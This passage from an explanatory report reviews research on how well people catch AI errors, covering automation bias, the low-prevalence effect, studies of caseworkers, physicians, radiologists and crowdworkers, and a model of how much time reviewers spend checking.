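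In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to raise the alarm for the tenth. Of the trainees who had only received the warning, 80% missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The next time the aid failed to raise an alarm, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% missed the fault). The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training.

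The aid gave a false diagnosis for the last fault of the test, and 74% of all the trainees followed it. Those who had seen missing alarms did no better than the rest. They had learned to watch for faults the aid missed, but not to question its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which the same paper summarises, trainees saw false diagnoses instead of missing alarms. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look harder for faults when the aid reported none. Similarly, practice in catching misread payslips might do little to help the benefits reviewer notice outdated income limits.

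The experiment also measured checking directly, because trainees had to click on an instrument to see its reading. The computer recorded whether they had looked at every reading needed to verify a diagnosis. Over the first nine faults, trainees who later caught the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on average, and those who later accepted it had looked at 49%.

But a fifth of the people who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading that could have proved it wrong, so complacency, in the sense of too little monitoring, cannot explain their error. The analysis included only 23 trainees, and this fifth amounts to three or four people. The finding therefore shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

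### The role of attention

Those trainees may have understood the readings and trusted the aid anyway, or they may have looked at the readings without taking them in. Each click displayed a reading for ten seconds, but the computer could not record what the trainee thought about it. This uncertainty is one reason to study complacency and automation bias together.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on automation complacency and automation bias and proposes a joint explanation based on attention. People with several tasks have to divide their attention, and they have reason to give less of it to a system that usually works well. They may then stop looking at the underlying information, or look at it without fully processing it. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so they learn to treat the shortcut as safe. When the system fails,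 they may miss a problem it didn't flag (an omission error) or follow its incorrect advice (a commission error).

The distinction can still be useful under this account. If reviewers never open the payslip, putting it beside the draft may help. Reviewers who already open it and still believe the draft would need something that makes them work out the income themselves. But the account does mean an employer can't tell from a record of opened documents whether anyone paid attention to them.

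Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Automation bias also affects teams, so adding a second person is not a dependable solution.

Another experiment in Skitka's report used the same flight simulation to test whether what people are told about an aid reduces their errors. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they *could* check the aid's instructions, some that they *must*, and some were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. These groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the aid's six wrong instructions, respectively. Only teaching people about the errors made a clear difference, but they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions,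 and the teaching did not reduce omission errors. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor having a second crew member affected either kind of error.

Warnings may reduce automation bias even if they cannot prevent it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that a warning made people less likely to take on the AI's bias in a simulated medical task. The participants were not medical experts, and the experiment was their only job. A warning may lose its effect on someone who sees it before each of 200 drafts. Similarly, students in Skitka's experiment did no better when "Verify" appeared on every instruction.

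### Why people miss rare errors

Even with no automated aid to rely on, people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a laboratory version of screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

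Experts can also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers in the session, compared with 30% in the clinic, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The session may have differed in other ways too, such as by having fewer interruptions.

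*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) discusses three possible mechanisms for the effect: people who rarely find a target may stop searching sooner, require stronger evidence before they report one, or pay less attention to features that targets share. Stopping sooner is a natural response to experience, because targets are nearly always absent. Some researchers have blamed hasty responses, since people can catch some of their mistakes when given a chance to correct them. However, Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect. In other studies they cite, showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not help.

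No one appears to have rerun the automation experiments of 1993, 1999 or 2008 in the past two years, but the low-prevalence effect has more recent support. Becker and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that adding extra targets, with feedback, helps people find the rare ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the low-prevalence effect in people who label data for AI systems, in both their individual and combined judgements. Combining judgements usually reduced errors. But in one set of tasks with 10% prevalence, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and adding more people did not reduce the miss rate. If most reviewers are likely to miss an error, a majority vote will probably miss it too.

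As an AI system becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer, so this effect is likely to make the people checking it miss a larger share of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that supervision will get easier as models improve. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. In a face recognition experiment reported in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026), stricter settings reduced the number of false matches but made the remaining ones harder for human reviewers to detect.

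Checkers can miss a larger share of errors but a smaller number. Based on Wolfe's figures, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 tools if 500 images contained one, but only three if ten images did. If the number of outputs stays the same, fewer errors will usually get through with a more accurate system, even though the checker catches a smaller share. The total can still rise if the system produces much more work. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

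These figures come from visual searches and may not carry over exactly to text. People looking for a tool or a tumour know what kind of thing they are looking for, while a reviewer of benefit decisions doesn't know what the error will be. A fixed list of facts to check might protect the reviewer somewhat, because it gives them a reason to continue after the first few facts are correct. But after a long run of correct drafts, they may not check the listed facts carefully enough to notice an error.

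### Is every missed error complacency?

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that a missed error does not prove complacency. Someone who is responsible for several things can only check each of them from time to time. The best schedule includes few checks of a source that seldom goes wrong, so even an ideal monitor will miss some events between checks. Moray argued that a missed error is evidence of complacency only if the person checked the source less often than was optimal.

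In Skitka's first experiment, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing. A student who glanced at it once every 20 seconds would therefore miss about half of these events. That schedule might still be sensible, since steering needed constant attention and the aid announced 94% of events. Students without an aid had more reason to look at the gauges. Their much lower miss rate shows that people looked less carefully with an aid, but not that they looked too little.

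It is harder to excuse the students for following incorrect instructions. Each instruction specified which gauge or map marking to check, and a quick look would have revealed the error. The students also knew that the gauges and map were always right. If they still had time to look, the optimal checking schedule would probably have included a glance before they pressed the button.

Bahner and colleagues came closer to answering Moray by recording what people looked at. Their standard, based on Moray's work, specified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. On average, the trainees looked at 60% of these readings. But checking every reading is optimal only if the last few are worth the time they take, and the trainees also had to manage the faults and do two side tasks. Their incomplete checking therefore does not by itself prove that they were complacent.

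The same problem arises with surveys of people who use AI. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 56 health professionals who regularly used generative AI for documents. They said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line. The other 30% may have been risky documents they neglected, or simple letters that did not need close reading. Some of the students whom Li and colleagues interviewed also adjusted their checking to the purpose of the task. If they judged the risks correctly, they were doing what Moray's ideal monitor would do.

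Suppose a caseworker has 20 seconds for a letter that takes four minutes to check. She reads the name, the amount and the first paragraph, then approves a draft with the wrong income. If she used those seconds as well as she could, she was not complacent. There is no evidence of automation bias either, because she never saw the payslip that contradicted the draft. Her behaviour still counts as overreliance, since she accepted a wrong output. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that this term can lead organisations to misunderstand the cause. They may respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every reason for such errors; a course on automation bias, for example, would not give the caseworker more time.

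In reply to Moray, a check can be inadequate even when the worker is not at fault. The claimant gets the same wrong letter whether the caseworker was careless or rushed. The optimal choice also depends on whose losses the calculation includes. Approving quickly may be best for a caseworker whose employer penalises delay, but not for a claimant who loses money because of an error. The employer set the 20-second limit, so it can't defend the result by saying the caseworker used the time well.

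A rushed worker might also be complacent, checking too little even when she has time. Her employer could test this by giving her four minutes per letter. If she opens the payslips and starts finding errors, time was probably the main problem. If she still approves letters after 20 seconds, complacency becomes a more likely explanation, at least where errors are common or serious enough to justify a longer look. If she opens the payslip, sees that the income is wrong and still approves the letter because she assumes the system knows better, more time alone will not solve the problem.

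## How many AI errors professionals catch

Most older experiments on complacency and automation bias tested students at simulated controls. Recent studies have given wrong AI outputs to people who do the work professionally, such as caseworkers, primary care doctors and radiologists.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly known as food stamps, helps low-income households in the US pay for food. Its rules are complicated, and many applicants turn to caseworkers at nonprofits, who may have to know a dozen or more such programmes. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbot suggestions would make these caseworkers' answers more accurate.

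The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles, with four years of experience on average, and gave each of them 45 multiple-choice questions based on common errors in real SNAP cases. Thirty-one caseworkers answered without help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, setting the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53% for some caseworkers to 100% for others. They asked everyone not to look anything up.

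Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. The average rose to 57% when the chatbot was right 53–73% of the time, 73% when it was right 80–93% of the time, and 76% when it was right at least 96% of the time. The questions were deliberately hard, and caseworkers would have got only 20–25% right by guessing.

To find out how wrong suggestions affect caseworkers' answers, Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at the 35 questions where at least some caseworkers received one. The table shows how many answers were correct.

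| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own. Accuracy on those questions fell from 75% to about 30%. On hard questions, caseworkers had less knowledge for a wrong suggestion to override, but those who saw one still did worse than if they had guessed.

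The figures for easy questions come from only four questions and probably exaggerate the fall a little. The researchers classed a question as easy if the caseworkers without suggestions did well on it, so some questions will have counted as easy only because those caseworkers were lucky.

Even so, the table gives a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot has to be to help. On an easy question, a correct suggestion adds about 10 percentage points and a wrong one subtracts about 45, so the chatbot has to be right more than 45.3 / (45.3 + 10.4) = 81% of the time. On a hard question, a correct suggestion adds 45 points and a wrong one subtracts only 9, so 17% is enough. A real chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles got 85% of the study's questions right. That is well above the threshold for hard questions but close to the one for easy questions, although it presumably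 did better than 85% on those.

### The underreliance plateau

The caseworkers also rejected a lot of correct advice. Their accuracy rose steadily with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, and then began to lag behind. Those with the best chatbots scored 76%, when they could have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. With a perfect chatbot, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the *AI underreliance plateau*, meaning that people consistently perform worse than the AI advice they are given.

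The paper attributes the plateau to a lack of trust, but its other results suggest the caseworkers' main difficulty was telling good suggestions from bad ones. Caseworkers said they followed roughly 70% of the suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

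Someone who agrees with a chatbot at a roughly fixed rate will accept too many errors from a poor one and reject too many correct answers from a good one. Encouraging that person to trust the chatbot more would make them reject fewer correct answers but accept more wrong ones. In this experiment, more trust would usually have helped overall, because even the worst chatbot was about as accurate as the caseworkers were alone. It would help less often for people who are more accurate than the tool in their subject.

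*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes a similar gap in a trial where 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Physicians who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why GPT-4 helped the physicians so little. They may, for example, have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

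The ban on looking things up probably worsened both of the caseworkers' problems. With the SNAP rules open, they could have confirmed a surprising suggestion or caught a wrong one. The experiment therefore tested their judgement more than their ability to verify answers. With only their judgement to go on, they spent little time on each question. The median was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so the chatbot improved the answers but saved almost no time.

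### Primary care doctors and drafted replies

Biro and colleagues tested doctors under conditions closer to everyday checking in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). The doctors received complete draft replies and could edit each one before "sending" it, as clinicians do with the reply tool at Mass General Brigham. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 replies to patients, four of which contained errors.

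Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average they missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one corrected them all. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

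Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed the error in each draft, at least four of the 20 must have edited it without correcting the error. Editing a text is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked it. A doctor may soften the tone or add a greeting without considering whether the diagnosis makes sense.

All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many would have made the same mistakes on their own. Even without a draft, a doctor writing to the parent of a vomiting child might think of a stomach bug first. The outdated vaccination advice seems less likely without a draft, because a doctor unsure of the current guidance would probably have looked it up before writing it down.

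### Physicians given a wrong diagnosis

A randomised trial can separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

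Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given sound recommendations and 73.3% in the group given partly wrong ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three would be twice the average. The share of correct first choices on those three would then have fallen by about 29 points, to roughly 62%. That would still be much better than the doctors who edited drafted replies did. The participants had more than 12 minutes for each case and could use their usual reference sources. Making a diagnosis also requires a doctor to think about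 the illness, while approving a letter may not. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some of them never saw the errors.

The trial could not measure whether the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it. He also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an "AI system" or a "human expert". The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, so what looks like a special tendency to trust machines may partly be the ordinary way people take advice when they are unsure.

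In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible remedy with 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a colour-coded traffic light with an accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or substantial. No group received only correct advice, so the trial cannot be used to estimate how much of the harm from incorrect advice the ratings prevented.

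### Radiologists reading mammograms

In the best-known earlier experiment on professionals, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

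| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists did not read any images without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also mentions. The gap between the columns therefore combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. For example, if very experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the images correctly alone, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points, not 37.

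*Automation bias in action*, a newer study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, filled this gap by having the same people read the same mammograms with and without AI. The readers were ten staff of the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They first read the mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas.

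AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports results for 60 cases. In 14 of them, the AI tool missed a cancer. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers unaided, but only 39% with the tool. In another 14 cases, the tool marked something harmless, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with it, up from 21% without it. They apparently dismissed many of the false alarms after looking at the marked area. When the tool marked nothing, readers had no particular area to examine, and eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly shorter and less frequent fixations.

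Another possible explanation is that the readers became less willing to call anything suspicious once they had the tool. They would then have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, whatever the marks showed. A reminder to keep searching might help with this problem, whereas better marks would help if the earlier explanation is right.

### When reporting an error means fixing it

A reviewer who finds an error usually has to correct it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether having to correct errors makes people less likely to report them. The 2,784 participants were crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, not professionals in the subject. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. Half only had to mark wrong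 figures, while the other half also had to enter the right value.

Participants who had to enter a value reported fewer errors, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, sex, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work made people more reluctant to report errors, but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Observers in vigilance research similarly grow more cautious over a long watch.

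Whether that is harmful depends on the value of the objections that are lost. The benefits reviewer receives 190 correct drafts and 10 wrong ones a day. Suppose a correction requirement lowers the rate of objections by two percentage points for both kinds of draft. The agency then avoids about four needless corrections a day and misses one additional error every five days, but a single missed error could lose a family its benefit. The effect could be larger in an office, because recalculating a claim and rewriting the letter is much more work than typing one number.

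Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they rejected more correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. Whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong didn't matter either. This is a little surprising, but three figures may be too few to form an opinion. Dratsch and colleagues, who deliberately began with correct suggestions to build trust, used ten.

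### Expertise, difficulty and type of error

The most experienced radiologists overcame wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which wrong advice misled radiologists in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before reading the images. When they gave their own reading first, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 61 of 180 cases, so forming an opinion first seems to have offered little protection. Junior readers followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases, but in only 20% when heatmaps highlighted the parts of the image behind the AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope reports that even with heatmaps, wrong advice misled senior readers in about one case in six.

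Among the caseworkers, by contrast, years of experience had only a weak association with accuracy, perhaps because a long career does not guarantee knowledge of the rule in question. Only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. Caseworkers also cover many programmes besides SNAP, whereas a radiologist with 20 years of experience has spent most of that time looking at images. Knowledge of the specific material probably protects a checker against AI errors more reliably than years in the job.

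The caseworkers were least accurate on hard questions, meaning those that people often get wrong unaided, but wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy most on easy ones. A manager who worries only about hard questions would therefore overlook much of the harm. An output can also be hard to verify, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to confirm independently.

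The crowdworkers caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category in the table, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. At most seven of the ten tables contained an error, so one confusing table could account for much of the difference. Still, the pattern is plausible. In the benefits office, a miscopied payslip would resemble the first kind of error, and treating two-weekly pay as half a month's income would resemble the last.

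The doctors' replies are an exception, because most physicians missed the misspelt medication as well as the dangerous diagnosis, although spotting a typo needs no deep reasoning. An error that is easy to confirm may still be hard to find. The physicians had a whole letter to read and no reason to look at that word in particular, whereas the crowdworkers had to judge a single number with the source table on the same screen.

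### A short test and a year of work

All these experiments contained far more errors than most checkers meet at work.

| Participants | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 125 caseworkers | 0–47%, depending on the group | Caseworkers without suggestions |
| 20 primary care physicians | 22% | None |
| 44 physicians diagnosing written cases | 50% in one group | Physicians who received only sound advice |
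| 27 radiologists | 30% after the first ten images | The same radiologists with correct suggestions |
| 10 breast screening readers | 47% | The same readers without AI |
| 2,784 crowdworkers | 40% or 70% | Crowdworkers who did not have to enter a value |

The benefits reviewer's system gets 5% of drafts wrong, well below nearly all of these error rates. Researchers include many errors because a lower rate would yield too little data. At 5%, a doctor who reviewed 18 drafts would see about one error on average, and 20 doctors would see too few to conclude much.

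An experiment in which a large share of the AI's recommendations are wrong makes the total harm from AI look greater than it would be in practice. The physicians with partly wrong advice lost 14 points when half the recommendations were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong and each error had done the same damage, they would have lost 1.4 points, and the benefit of the correct recommendations could easily have outweighed that loss. This can happen in real screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. These results do not show how many of the AI's mistakes the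 radiologists caught, but any they missed did not cancel out the benefit.

Tests probably overstate the share of errors that people catch at work, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, as they usually are outside tests (the low-prevalence effect). In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe raises the same concern about breast screening, where about 0.4% of women have the disease. The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested missed more cancers in the clinic than in a test session. Tests also tend to be short and free of interruptions, and people know that someone is studying their performance, which should also help them find errors.

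Frequent errors do not guarantee careful checking, though. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten hospital doctors predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed admission. Half the predictions were wrong, and the doctors knew that some would be. On average, they complied with 86% of the predictions. If compliance means agreeing with the prediction, they accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones, even if they agreed with every correct one.

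Some features of these tests may also make people seem worse at catching errors than they are at work. The caseworkers could not consult the rules. Doctors who read about an invented patient cannot draw on years of knowing that patient, and nobody suffers if they are wrong. People who use a system for a year may also learn where it tends to fail. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. About 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. The clinicians did better than people in most of the experiments above, but they could compare the diagnosis with the heart tracing on the same page, and few office checkers have such an easy comparison.

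Errors are rarer at work than in tests, which makes reviewers less likely to catch them, but reviewers at work have better access to evidence, which makes them more likely to. No experiment has measured both effects for people who review text. When the evidence and the time are the same, the share caught in a test is more likely to be too high than too low. Suppose the agency gives its reviewers a one-hour trial in which one draft in three is wrong, and they catch 60% of the errors. It should expect them to catch a smaller share when one draft in 20 is wrong, unless the job gives them something they lacked in the trial, such as the claimant's full file.

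## Time: how much checking fits in a working day

The benefits reviewer would need 800 minutes a day to check all 200 drafts in full, more than five times the 150 minutes available. The reviewer can either spend 45 seconds on each draft or check about 37 in full and approve the rest unread.

The reviewer doesn't know which ten drafts are wrong and might pick the 37 at random. On average, those 37 would include about 1.9 of the errors (10 × 37.5 / 200), and about eight wrong decisions would go out each day. This is the best case, because it assumes a full check always finds the error and corrections take no time. Confidence scores might help the reviewer choose better than at random, but they would not increase the time available for checking.

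The number of errors the reviewer would catch in 45 seconds per draft is less obvious. If the errors are easy to see, a quick look at every draft could catch more of them than 37 full checks would. But if opening the file and finding the payslips takes a minute, the reviewer would catch almost nothing.

### Time needed, allotted and chosen

Checking involves three amounts of time. The time *needed* is how long a full check takes, which is four minutes for the reviewer. The time *allotted* is what the employer leaves for checking after other duties, which is 45 seconds per draft. The time *chosen* is what the worker spends, which can be less than either.

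If the employer allots less time than a check needs, it can hire more reviewers, send them fewer drafts or make each check faster. If workers choose to spend less time than they are allotted, they may use any extra minutes for phone calls instead.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of interviewees said that whether they verified an answer depended on the likely consequences of an error. One was more likely to check if a mistake would matter a lot, if they could not judge the answer from their own knowledge, or if the answer seemed illogical. The last test works poorly on well-written drafts, whose errors may look logical.

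A tight time limit can also lead people to check less. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a study of a tool that answers questions about research papers and shows the evidence for each claim. Participants had around 20 minutes for their tasks. One said, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint", and reported spending less time on revising and checking. Others complained that the system was slow. Showing the evidence helps only if people have time to read it, and a slow system leaves them less time.

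Employers may allot too little time for checking because people misjudge how much time AI saves. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. The tools have improved, so the 19% figure is probably out of date. But a manager who decides how much checking time to allow by asking staff how much faster they work with AI could still overestimate the savings.

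### A model of the decision to check

A worker may check too little without being lazy, biased or mistaken about the AI. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show this in *Delegation and Verification under AI* with a mathematical model of a worker who chooses what is best for themselves.

The worker first decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to the AI. (In the benefits office, the agency has already made this decision.) After delegating, the worker chooses how much effort to put into checking. With more effort, the worker finds more errors, but with diminishing returns, because the obvious errors are found first. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task by hand.

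Each step has a cost for the worker, who weighs it against what they personally gain from a correct result or lose from a wrong one. The net gain from checking is

(1 − p_a)((b + ℓ)p_w − C_w)φ(s) − C_v(s)

The table defines the symbols and gives the values from the paper's main example, for a worker of middling efficiency.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p_a | Probability that the AI's output is right | 0.65 |
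| b | Worker's benefit from a correct result | 8 |
| ℓ | Worker's loss from a wrong result | 6 |
| p_w | Probability that the worker gets the task right by hand | 0.75 |
| C_w | Worker's cost of doing the task by hand | 2.5 |
| s | Checking effort, from 0 to 1 | The worker chooses |
| α | Worker's skill at checking, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| φ(s) | Probability of detecting an AI error with effort s | 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) |
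| C_v(s) | Worker's cost of checking with effort s | s |

The AI makes an error with probability 1 − p_a, and the worker detects it with probability φ(s). The worker then redoes the task at cost C_w and succeeds with probability p_w. Success turns a loss of ℓ into a benefit of b, so redoing the task is worth (b + ℓ)p_w − C_w on average. The worker incurs the cost of checking, C_v(s), whether or not there is an error.

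With these values, finding an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker. Since 35% of outputs are wrong, finding every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per output. The first bit of effort finds errors at a rate of 2α, and each unit of effort subtracts 1 from the worker's gain, so checking is worthwhile only if 2.8 × 2α is greater than 1, which means α must exceed 0.18. Workers whose skill is below that level do best for themselves by accepting everything. The others choose the effort at which a little more checking would add as much to their gain as it subtracts.

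| Checking skill α | Effort the worker chooses | Share of AI errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 58% |

If the AI is right 95% of the time, like the benefits system, finding every error is worth only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 per output, and checking is worthwhile only if the checker's skill, α, exceeds 1.25. Skill in this example cannot exceed 1, so even the best checker would approve every draft unread. For that person, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI's accuracy reaches about 94%.

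People might still check a system with 95% accuracy. Huang and colleagues chose the values to make the pattern visible, and a reviewer who might lose their job over one bad decision would have a much larger ℓ. The comparison between the two accuracy levels is more informative than the thresholds. Errors are one seventh as common at 95% accuracy as at 65%, so the same effort brings one seventh of the reward. The low-prevalence effect makes rare errors harder to notice, and in this model people also have less reason to look for them.

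### Gradual decline and sudden jumps

In the main version of the model, the effort a worker chooses to put into checking decreases gradually to zero as skill falls towards 0.18, so a worker just above that threshold behaves almost like one just below it.

The sudden change comes earlier, when the worker chooses between manual work and delegation. The gain from delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so a worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. For someone who is poor at checking but quick at the task itself, accepting the AI's output lowers the chance of success from 75% to 65%, a loss of 14 × 0.1 = 1.4. This worker does everything by hand if the burden of manual work is slightly below 1.4, and delegates everything without checking if it is slightly above. A tiny difference between two workers, or a slightly more tiring week for one of them, can therefore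 lower the success rate by ten percentage points.

If a little checking finds almost no errors, a small difference in skill can determine whether a worker checks at all. Huang and colleagues also try a detection function with this property, φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs²). With the other values unchanged, a worker with a skill of 0.44 does not check at all, while one with a skill of 0.45 checks with full effort and finds 36% of the errors. The same kind of jump can occur when starting a check takes a lot of effort. Reviewing benefit drafts may well be like this, because a reviewer who has to open the claim file before learning anything has little reason to do only part of a check.

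### What a time limit adds

In Huang and colleagues' basic model, workers can always choose to put in more effort. An extension of the model limits the time or mental effort available for manual work and checking. Some people who would have done the task by hand no longer can, and those who are also poor at checking delegate it to the AI and accept the result unread. A deadline can therefore cause overreliance in people who would have preferred not to use the AI.

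For people who do check, a limit matters only if it is lower than the effort they would have chosen. The paper's limit of 0.6 barely affects the best checker, who would have chosen 0.68 and now finds 55% of errors instead of 58%. The benefits reviewer's limit of 45 seconds is much tighter, equal to an effort of about 0.19 if a full four-minute check counts as 1.

Whether the reviewer should take a quick look at everything or do 37 full checks also depends on which of the two detection functions is used. The table assumes a skill of 1. In this model, even full effort misses some errors, so 37 full checks catch fewer than 1.9 errors.

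| | 45 seconds on all 200 drafts | Full checks of about 37 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| The first seconds find the most | 2.7 errors caught | 1.2 errors caught |
| The first seconds find almost nothing | 0.3 errors caught | 1.2 errors caught |

The agency can influence which row applies. If the payslips appear beside the draft, a reviewer may notice a wrong income within seconds. If they are in a separate system, the reviewer would do better to check fewer drafts and check each one properly.

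### The missing sense of duty

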